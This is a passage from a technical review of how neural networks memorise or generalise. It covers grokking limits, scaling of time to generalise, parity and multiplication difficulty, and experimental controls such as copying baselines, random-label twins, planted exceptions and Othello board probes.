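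At the primes 193, 197 and 199, no tested network size had a delay in all ten runs. Five exceptions occurred beyond the predicted limit, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. Some individual runs still had delays. In the main set of runs at 197, 31 of the 177 with a usable result showed a delay of one to six epochs.

The theory also correctly predicted that grokking would return with a smaller training share, which leaves fewer answers to memorise. At 197, Song and Ye lowered the share from 50 to 40, 30 and 25 per cent. Delays again appeared in every run, starting at about 760,000, 210,000 and 110,000 parameters respectively, although these tests used only five runs per size.

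The explanation for the limit is weaker than these results suggest. Song and Ye's formulas predict no crossing at the six primes from 173 to 197, but when they measured both times directly, the curves crossed at all six. They also fitted the formulas only to values of f above 0.22, while the critical point lies at f = 0.07. Their other memorising curve, 12.07 exp(11.11 f), covers that region and gives about 27 epochs there instead of nine. Using it in the same calculation would move the limit below 120, which would contradict their results for primes up to 139.

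Song and Ye acknowledge several weaknesses. The main comparison has only ten data points, one per prime. The measured generalising time probably includes some memorising. Researchers would also have to recalibrate the formulas for each new training set-up. Tests with deeper networks were inconclusive because Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the first consistent delay in only two of 25 cases.

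### The share of data and the width of the network

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how four settings affect the time to generalise. The experiment used perceptrons with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, in 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen questions within 150,000 steps. Their times followed

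T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where H is the network's width, D is the share of the table used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay.

Doubling the share of data made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times as fast. Halving the time would require about 40 per cent more data or a network 13 times as wide. Wider networks need more computation per step, so they use more computation in total even though they generalise in fewer steps.

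Kataria and Song and Ye agree that larger networks generalise in less training time and that more data favours generalising over memorising, but they disagree about how much size matters. In Song and Ye's formula, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters and makes generalisation between four and five times as fast. The studies used different designs, and Song and Ye included much narrower networks, where extra width may matter more. Neither study's exponent is likely to hold for networks in general. In language models, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found the reverse effect of size on most of its datasets, where a network of 35 million parameters reached 80 per cent validation accuracy before one of 130 million.

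Kataria's formula leaves 27 per cent of the variation unexplained and is based on only three widths, mostly with one run per combination. Kataria reports that repeated runs vary by at most 18 per cent, but the paper's table of repeats includes one combination with 68 per cent. The formula must also fail when data are scarce. It implies that cutting the training share from 30 to 29 per cent adds 7 per cent to the time, far less than the 40 to 50 per cent that Power and colleagues measured on their task.

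Kataria also proposes a critical level of weight decay, about 1.0, below which networks cannot generalise. Yet more than half of the networks in the sweep generalised, including many at the lowest setting, 0.1. Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay. The boundary probably shows which networks generalise within 150,000 steps, rather than which would ever generalise.

More data does not always speed up generalisation. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to fill in the table of scores used to align two short DNA strings. The networks reached high accuracy in the fewest training steps with an intermediate number of examples, and needed more steps with larger training sets. On three-digit multiplication, extra data helped at first and then made little difference.

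So and colleagues also attached four random bits to each correct table, so that one network had to learn a rule and memorise at the same time. With small training sets, it learned the tables and the random bits at a similar pace. With larger ones, it fitted the tables first, even though they were much longer than the random bits, and the random bits took longer to learn as the training set grew. This supports Song and Ye's finding that memorising takes more time as the dataset grows. It also shows that the two processes overlap, because the network answered new questions correctly before it had finished memorising.

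### Parity with more secret bits

As a problem grows, a network may fail because it runs out of storage, because the training set covers too little of the input space for similar examples to help, or because gradient descent does not find the rule. Adding secret bits to the running example isolates the last cause, since the input space, the coverage and the dataset complexity stay the same.

| Secret bits | Possible rules | Accuracy of the best vote among training strings | Examples needed by gradient training, roughly |
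|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,880 | Practically 100% | 250 |
| 5 | 658,008 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 7 | 18.6 million | 77% | 400,000 |
| 10 | 848 million | 54% | 100 million |
| 20 | 138 billion | 50% | 10^16 |

The third column is for interpolation. It assumes a vote among all ten million training strings, each weighted optimally by its distance from the new string. This in effect adds up the evidence for every possible rule. One rule is right and the others add noise, so the accuracy is about Φ(√(N/R)), where N is the number of examples, R is the number of possible rules and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Interpolation works well with five secret bits and is almost useless with ten, even though coverage is the same.

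The last column follows a conjecture, cited in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), that the number of examples needed grows as n^(k/2) for k secret bits among n. The column omits constant factors, so only its trend is meaningful.

In every row, the examples contain enough information to identify the rule. Even with 20 secret bits, specifying the rule takes only 37 bits, and a few dozen random examples usually single it out. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds it almost instantly. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) contrasts this with gradient descent. If the strings are independent and the gradients have limited precision, gradient descent cannot avoid the steep growth in steps that Barak and colleagues observed. The paper also proves that some gradient methods avoid this growth when the examples form a random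 walk, in which successive strings are closely related. Other gradient methods do not avoid it even then. The difficulty therefore depends on the training method and the order of the data as well as on the rule.

A larger network can make the search easier. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that, for k secret bits, tests every possible group of k − 1 input bits in parallel and can identify the whole secret set from one sufficiently precise gradient. Its hidden layer needs k times as many units as there are such groups. For 40-bit strings, that is 2,340 units with three secret bits and 2.7 billion with ten. A single unit can also identify the set from one gradient if that gradient is precise enough.

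Wrong answers in the training data make the problem hard for every known method, including those that don't use gradients. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best known algorithm for sparse parity with noise takes time n^(ck), with c below 1, and researchers conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to k for any algorithm. Planting random exceptions in a parity dataset to see whether a network stores them may therefore also make the rule much harder to find.

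The same jump in difficulty appears when parity is applied repeatedly. So and colleagues trained transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that a fixed rule updates again and again. The networks learned Rule 90, which replaces each cell with the parity of its two neighbours, but struggled to generalise within the training budget on Rule 150, which also includes the cell itself in the parity.

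When the search fails, the training score shows whether the network memorised its training strings, as Paren's transformer did, or learned almost nothing, as the networks of Altabaa and colleagues did on the parity of all bits.

### Multiplication with more digits

There are about 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers to multiply, and adding a digit to both numbers makes that count 100 times larger. In the method children learn at school, one adds up the products of the matching digits for each column of the answer, along with the carry from the column to the right, then writes down the last digit and carries the rest.

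In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, less than 0.1% of the possible inputs.

| Training method | Layers | New products right |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 2 | About 1% |
| Final answers only | 12 | About 1% |
| Final answers, plus a penalty for mispredicting each column's running total | 2 | 99% |
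| Written working, gradually removed during training | 2 | 100% |

The two-layer network succeeded with the same number of training products when the training method changed, so neither storage nor coverage can explain the failures. The networks trained only on final answers got about 1 per cent of their training products right, so they had not memorised them. They learned the outer digits of the answer, which depend on few digit products, but never the middle ones. They were trained for at most 60 epochs, which is short compared with most experiments on memorisation, so longer training might at least have let them store more answers.

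Both successful methods gave the network extra information about intermediate results. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that putting spaces between the digits could also help. Their transformer had 4.8 million parameters and trained on a million four-digit products. It got 1 per cent of new products right without the spaces, and 78, 80 and 89 per cent in three runs with them. The network again learned the outer digits first, and most of its remaining errors were off by one in the middle digits.

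The spaces add no information about the answer. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help by giving the network a separate position to work out each digit. However, the extra positions also allow more computation, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The researchers trained the version without spaces only once. When the network could write out its working, it reached 100 per cent within 13,000 steps.

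This network probably could not have stored its training set. Storing a million eight-digit answers with no pattern would take about 26.6 million bits, while 4.8 million parameters can hold about 17 million bits at 3.6 bits each. Each product also appeared only about 13 times in training.

The size of the input space is a poor guide to how hard the rule is to find. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers can learn to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit, a task with about 10^51 possible inputs. Each digit of the answer depends directly on one digit product and a carry of at most eight, whereas a middle digit in the product of two four-digit numbers depends on four digit products and a larger carry.

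A suitable design can remove most of the difficulty. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network that repeatedly applies one small local update, like a cellular automaton. It has only 321 parameters and was trained on binary numbers of two to six bits, but it multiplied without error at every tested length up to 4,096 bits. At 32 bits per parameter, it can store about 10,000 bits, which is too few even for a table of the 4,096 products of two six-bit numbers, since that would take about 49,000 bits.

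The paper also varied the network's size, with ten runs at each size. Three runs succeeded with 81 parameters, nine with 161, and all ten with both 321 and 641. Some of the smallest networks learned the rule, so 81 parameters are enough to represent it. The extra parameters mainly made the rule easier to find in training.

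## Controls, and evidence from inside the network

A network with 321 parameters is too small to store a large table of answers, but most networks are big enough. Their test scores are hard to interpret until the experimenter compares them with the scores cruder methods would get on the same inputs.

### What cruder methods would score

The crudest method always gives the most common training answer. It scores 50 per cent on parity with fair bits and 61 per cent on the greatest common divisor, but it can score anything on a region reserved from training. If the experimenter reserves the strings with ones in all three secret positions, every correct answer there is "odd". Four of the seven combinations left in training have the answer "even", so a network that always gave the most common training answer would score zero on the reserved strings. A network that happened to answer "odd" to anything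 unfamiliar would score 100 per cent without having learned parity. The experimenter can avoid this problem by reserving the strings with ones in two secret positions and one irrelevant position, because half of those strings are odd and half are even.

A better method copies the answer of the most similar training example. In the running example, an average of 0.93 of the ten million training strings differ from a new string in at most four positions, and 6.9 differ in at most five. The closest one is four positions away in 51 per cent of cases and five away in 39 per cent. Its answer is right if an even number of the differing positions are secret. With two secret bits and four differing positions, either both secret bits are among the 36 positions that match or both are among the four that differ. The probability of this is

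(36 × 35 + 4 × 3) / (40 × 39) = 82 per cent.

With five differing positions it is 78 per cent, and the average over all distances is 80 per cent. The same calculation for other numbers of secret bits gives:

| Secret bits | Score from copying the closest training string |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 51% |

A network that scores 75 per cent on the parity of two bits therefore does worse than copying would, even though its score is well above chance. A score of 60 per cent on the parity of ten bits is better than any blend of similar strings could achieve.

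Chance is the wrong baseline in a reserved region too. With three secret bits (a, b and c), three irrelevant ones (p, q and r) and ten million training strings from outside the region, copying gives these scores:

| Reserved strings | Score from copying the closest training string |
|---|---|
| a = b = c = 1 | 10% |
| a = b = p = 1 | 37% |
| p = q = r = 1 | 75% |

A score of 75 per cent in the last region would not be evidence that the network has learned a rule. In the other two regions, a network that guessed would score about 50 per cent, so a score well below that suggests that the network is blending similar strings.

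Copying a single neighbour is also a weaker form of interpolation than the ten-position vote, so the experimenter should try several numbers of neighbours and several distance measures, and use the best result as the baseline.

### The loss gap

Accuracy can hide memorisation, because a network may answer both training inputs and fresh ones correctly but be more confident about the training inputs. This difference in confidence shows up as a lower average loss on the training inputs. Suppose a lookup table has room for 3.6 million bits and stores ten million one-bit answers imprecisely. Its average loss is 0.64 bits on training inputs and 1 bit on fresh ones, where it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The gap of 0.36 bits, multiplied by ten million examples, equals the 3.6 million bits the table has stored.

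A gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on unseen examples shows that the network's answers depend on which examples it was trained on. The absence of a gap rules out a lookup table but not a shortcut, because a network that always answers "odd" has no gap, just like one that computes parity.

### Twins with random labels

A random-label control is a second network trained on the same inputs with the same settings, but with randomly drawn answers, so it can only memorise. If the original network fits its training set and the control cannot, the original has probably used a pattern. If both fit, the original could have memorised its answers, so the experimenter has to compare how long the two networks took to fit and how they behave on new inputs.

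Attri and Guth also trained networks on random pixels with random labels. Photographs share edges and textures, which might help a network tell them apart even when the labels are arbitrary. Random pixels lack these features, and they were harder to memorise. When the researchers raised the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, networks did not fully memorise the larger sets of random pixels within 100 epochs, although they did memorise photographs with random labels. The inputs in the running example are already random, so an ordinary random-label control is enough there.

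A twin shows how much the network could memorise, but not how much the original did. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this within the original network. They give each training picture a random label in addition to its true one, and add an extra output layer trained to predict the random label from the network's last hidden layer. Only the extra layer learns from the random labels, so the rest of the network trains as usual.

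In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels. Its accuracy began to rise slightly before the gap between training and test accuracy opened. An extra layer attached to an untrained network could not learn the labels, so the network's training must have made them predictable. The signal was almost absent after the first of the 12 layers and strong in the later ones.

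The measure shows that the hidden layer distinguishes individual pictures, but not that the network uses this information to classify them. An experimenter could test this further by training an extra layer on top of the same frozen network, using random labels for pictures the network was not trained on. If the extra layer does equally well, the hidden layer describes any picture in enough detail to identify it, and the 70 per cent is weak evidence of memorisation.

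Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. This reduced the random-label score to chance on two datasets. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, to 68.5 per cent, but did not improve on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Reducing memorisation therefore does not always improve generalisation.

### Planting exceptions

Planted exceptions test for a rule and for memorisation in the same network. If the generator reverses one training answer in a hundred, a network that only computes parity gets all of these exceptions wrong and all fresh strings right, while a lookup table gets the exceptions right and guesses on fresh strings. To get both the exceptions and the fresh strings right, a network must compute parity and also memorise the exceptions.

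Reversed answers make better exceptions than random ones, because half of all random one-bit answers agree with the rule by chance. The experimenter can also flip one irrelevant bit in each exception and test the network on the resulting string. A network that has stored only the exceptions should give the answer that follows the rule, while one that copies answers from similar strings will often give the reversed answer.

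The rules-and-facts model of Farné and colleagues gives exact conditions for both learning a rule and memorising facts in a simple case. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the rule is a weighted sum that gives +1 or −1 according to its sign. A share ε of the training labels are random, and these are the facts. The learner compares inputs using a fixed similarity function with two relevant parts. One part, of strength μ₁², responds to the kind of pattern in the rule. The other, of strength μ⋆², combines all more complicated patterns, which don't help the learner with the rule but let it store individual labels.

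If μ⋆ is zero, the learner is purely linear. It can learn the rule well or recall the facts well, but no amount of regularisation lets it do both. With any μ⋆ above zero, it can recall every fact if regularisation is close to zero. For learners trained on squared error, recalling every fact costs no accuracy on the rule when

μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This ratio is 0.57 when there are almost no facts, 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are random and 1.45 when a fifth are. Below the value for a given share of random labels, the learner needs regularisation to reach its best accuracy on the rule, and regularisation makes it forget some facts. Above that value, the learner recalls all the facts but applies the rule less accurately than it could.

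Even the best of these learners uses its data inefficiently. When there are many examples, its error on the rule is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so it needs four times as many to halve the error. An ideal learner that knew how the data were generated would need only twice as many.

Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features. They used 6,144 photographs from CIFAR-10, labelling cats +1 and dogs −1 and giving random labels to 1,228 cars. After training each network, they froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. They then compared the networks at the amount that gave each one its best results on new cats and dogs. A network with random, untrained features failed to reproduce a substantial share of the car labels. A trained network with two layers missed fewer,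 and a trained network with four layers and about the same number of parameters reproduced them all.

This test is easier than the parity version because the cars look different from the cats and dogs, so the network can treat them separately. In the parity version, an exception planted among random strings looks like any other string. The researchers caution that their experiment does not show that depth alone made the difference.

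### What a perfect test score proves

If a network gives wrong answers on a share p of inputs, the chance that it gets n independent test inputs right is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n.

With 95 per cent confidence, a network that makes no mistakes on n inputs has an error rate below about 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 inputs and 0.01 per cent for 30,000. One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. If the experimenter tests ten reserved regions and wants all ten bounds to hold together, the bound for a region with no mistakes becomes about 5.3/n.

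The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so a test on fresh strings does not bound the error on a reserved region. The test inputs must also be independent. Positions from one Othello game are not independent, because one mistake about the board can cause several illegal moves in a row. It is therefore safer to count each game, rather than each move, as one test input.

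The bound also covers only the network tested. Another network trained with the same settings may do something else, as happened when four of Charton and Kempe's ten networks learned their task and the other six did not. If r training runs all succeed, the true failure rate of the procedure could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/r).

For five runs the limit is 45 per cent, and for ten it is 26 per cent. It falls below 5 per cent only after 59 successes without a failure. Most experimenters cannot do that many runs, but they can at least report every result separately.

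### Whether two networks agree

Comparing networks with one another gives further evidence.

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves. Keep symmetric copies of an example in the same half.
2. Train one network on each half.
3. Give both networks the same fresh inputs and count how often their answers match.
4. Repeat the comparison in the reserved region.

The next table shows what to expect in the running example, where each half contains five million fair-bit strings and the test uses fresh fair-bit strings. The second-to-last row applies if a shortcut has survived from training on biased bits.

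| What both networks do | Right answers | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the string, or guess if it is not stored | 50% | 50% |
| Copy the closest training string | 72% | 59% |
| Take the ten-position vote | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| Always answer "odd" | 50% | 100% |
| Compute parity | 100% | 100% |

If two networks are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they give the same answer on a two-answer task with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree more often than this, they make the same mistakes more often than chance, which suggests a common shortcut. The networks must be trained on non-overlapping halves of the data, because two networks that copied the closest string from the same training set would always agree.

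Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same set of randomly labelled pictures. The networks memorised the labels but disagreed on new pictures. Their labels for each new picture were spread evenly over the ten classes, so two networks should agree only about one time in ten. Retraining on the same data can therefore also reveal memorisation, but only if the memorising networks give different outputs for unseen inputs.

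The best-known use of separate training sets is in a study of diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly applying a network trained to remove noise. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of such networks on sets of face photographs with no pictures in common, then gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise.

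With up to 100 photographs in each training set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, it produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either set, so their output was almost independent of which photographs they were trained on.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that agreement between two networks does not reveal errors that both share. They demonstrated such an error on artificial pictures for which they partly knew the best way to remove noise. Their network retained some patterns that the best method would have discarded, and a second network with the same design could do the same.

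### Copies in generated pictures

In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) later looked for copies directly by comparing each generated picture with the training set and with a large collection of other generated pictures.

- A memorised picture has near-copies in both.
- A spurious picture has near-copies among the generated pictures but not in the training set.
- A generalised picture has near-copies in neither.

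As the training set grew, memorised pictures became rarer and generalised ones more common. Spurious pictures were most common around the transition. For example, the model repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve, although every similar shirt in the training set had two sleeves or none. A test that only searched the training set for copies would have counted this picture as new. Pham (2026) reports in the thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that narrower networks stop copying at smaller training set sizes. The number of spurious pictures found also depends on how many pictures the experimenter generates, since generating twice as many revealed more spurious ones.

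The usual comparison between training and test data can fail completely on generative models. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, measured the distance from the overall distribution of generated pictures to the training pictures and to the test pictures. The two distances stayed almost equal throughout training, even as the model went from producing new pictures to copying training pictures. The training and test pictures come from the same distribution, so a collection of copies resembles both about equally well. The loss on test pictures did show the change, rising away from the training loss when copying began.

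In October 2026, Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, proposed an exact statistical test for copying.

1. Set aside a random part of the available pictures before training, and draw equal numbers of training and held-out pictures.
2. Choose a score that measures how much more the generated pictures resemble the training pictures than the held-out ones.
3. Pool the two sets, relabel them at random as "training" and "held-out", and calculate the score again. Repeat this 199 times.
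4. Add one to the number of relabellings that score at least as high as the real labels, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

If the model does not depend on which pictures it was trained on, the real labels are no different from any random relabelling, and the p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for any score and any number of pictures.

Majhi and Bagchi applied the test to 28 image generators whose copying they could check. Four copied at least a fifth of their samples from the training set, and the other 24 copied almost nothing. One score was the share of generated images whose closest real image was a training image. It detected all four copiers but also gave significant results for seven of the other 24. A second score, which counted only near-duplicates, detected the same four and gave no significant results for the other 24.

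The models behind the seven results did depend on their training pictures, so the results were not false alarms in the statistical sense. But a model can depend on its training pictures without reproducing them, and only the second score separates the two. The second score was also more sensitive to copying. When the researchers planted ten copies among 500 generated pictures, it detected them every time, while the first score needed about 50 copies.

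An older test, by Meehan and colleagues, gave significant results for ten of the 24. It checks whether generated pictures lie closer to the training set than held-out pictures do, which can happen without copying. Majhi and Bagchi built a model that had no access to the training data and only produced points near the centre of the distribution. For this model, the older test gave strong evidence of copying, while the relabelling test gave a p-value of 0.91.

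The relabelling method would also work for the loss gap. The experimenter pools the losses on equal numbers of training examples and fresh examples from the same generator, with no example in both sets, and shuffles the "training" and "fresh" labels. A significant gap shows that the network depends on the particular examples it was trained on, and the size of the gap shows how much.

### Reading the Othello board

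The tests so far examine only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers its layers calculate for a given input. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict a property of the input from these activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

Li and colleagues trained probes on their Othello network to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. One baseline, always answering "empty", is wrong 47 per cent of the time. A probe on an untrained network is a better baseline, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves.

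| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, while a two-layer probe can combine them in more complicated ways. A powerful probe might work out the board from the moves by itself, in which case its success would reveal nothing about the network. That is unlikely here, because the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong when applied to an untrained network.

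Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. Counting both missing and illegal moves, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes on the possible positions and 0.06 on the impossible ones. The network's original predictions, compared with the legal moves on the same altered boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 mistakes.

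The impossible positions are the stronger evidence. No game in the training set could have reached them, so the network cannot have memorised the legal moves for each whole board.

The poor results of the linear probes depended on what the probes had to predict. According to *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes work well if they predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two facts. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher asked for the information in the wrong form.

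Chawla and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of Othello and variants with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could change a network's moves in the variants nearly as well as probes trained on the variants themselves, so each network represented the boards of different games in much the same way.

Another variant kept the rules but gave every square a different token. The directions that the probes found for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After the best possible rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98. However, the rotation is flexible enough to raise even randomly shuffled probes to 0.68, so the baseline for judging the 0.98 is 0.68 rather than zero.

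### Recovering the method

Sometimes researchers can work out the whole calculation. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on addition modulo a prime p used trigonometry. Such a network can represent each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, for a few different whole numbers k. Identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

then let it calculate the cosine and sine for a + b without adding the numbers directly. It gives each possible answer c the score

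Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the chosen values of k. When c is the correct answer, every angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. Any other answer scores lower. With p = 113 and only k = 1, the next best answer would score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. Using several values of k widens the margin, because a wrong answer that scores well for one value usually scores badly for another.

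This method works for every pair of numbers without stored sums. It is also stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the researcher can check its predictions of the network's answers on the entire table.

Identifying a network's whole method takes a lot of work, and researchers sometimes disagree about which method it uses. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, therefore looked for individual mathematical properties. They trained networks on group operations, which combine two members of a set into a third. Examples are addition modulo 100 and applying two rearrangements of five objects in sequence.

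For addition modulo 100, Kvinge and colleagues compared how often networks gave the same answer to a + b and b + a with how often they did so for other pairs with equal sums. Agreement between swapped pairs rose sooner during training, and their activations were more alike. Kvinge and colleagues call each result weak evidence on its own, but together the results suggest that the networks had learned something about order. A transformer's design favours this outcome because it represents a token with the same numbers in either position.

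They found no sign that the networks treated zero as special. When they removed a number g from all training questions, the networks could not answer g + 0. But this test may be impossible to pass. Each number was an arbitrary token, so unless the network uses the same representations for inputs and outputs, nothing in training indicates which output corresponds to the input g.

Kvinge and colleagues also used probes to detect subgroups, which are smaller sets closed under the same operation. One example is the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. They compared each probe with one trained to recognise a random set of the same size. The real subgroups were usually easier to detect, but results varied greatly between runs, and probes did hardly better than guessing on some networks that had learned the operation well. On rearrangements of five objects, the probes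 failed on networks that had learned the task within 20 to 50 epochs and succeeded on those that took more than 100, which suggests that equally accurate networks can reach their answers in different ways.

### A rule or many small ones

Some researchers think networks such as the Othello one rely on many local heuristics instead of one general rule. One heuristic might be that a particular square is a legal move if the next two squares to its right hold the opponent's discs and the third holds the player's own. Another would cover the same pattern one row down.

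The interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, but they cannot show whether it does so with a general rule or a collection of heuristics. Even an impossible board consists mostly of familiar lines, so heuristics learned on ordinary boards would still work.

In Othello, a complete set of heuristics would give the same moves as the rule, and so would a complete table of line states. There are only 960 cases to learn, each defined by an empty square outside the centre, a direction and the number of discs trapped in that direction. The practical question is whether the network has learned every case, including those that rarely or never occur in training.

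Leaving the five-disc captures along the fourth row out of the training games can test whether the network has learned a general rule for captures, and a probe can then help explain a failure. If the network misses these captures in new games but a probe still reads the board correctly just before each missed move, the network has probably failed to learn that type of capture. If the probe also misreads the board, the network may have lost track of the position, and the missed moves are weak evidence about whether it has learned the general rule.
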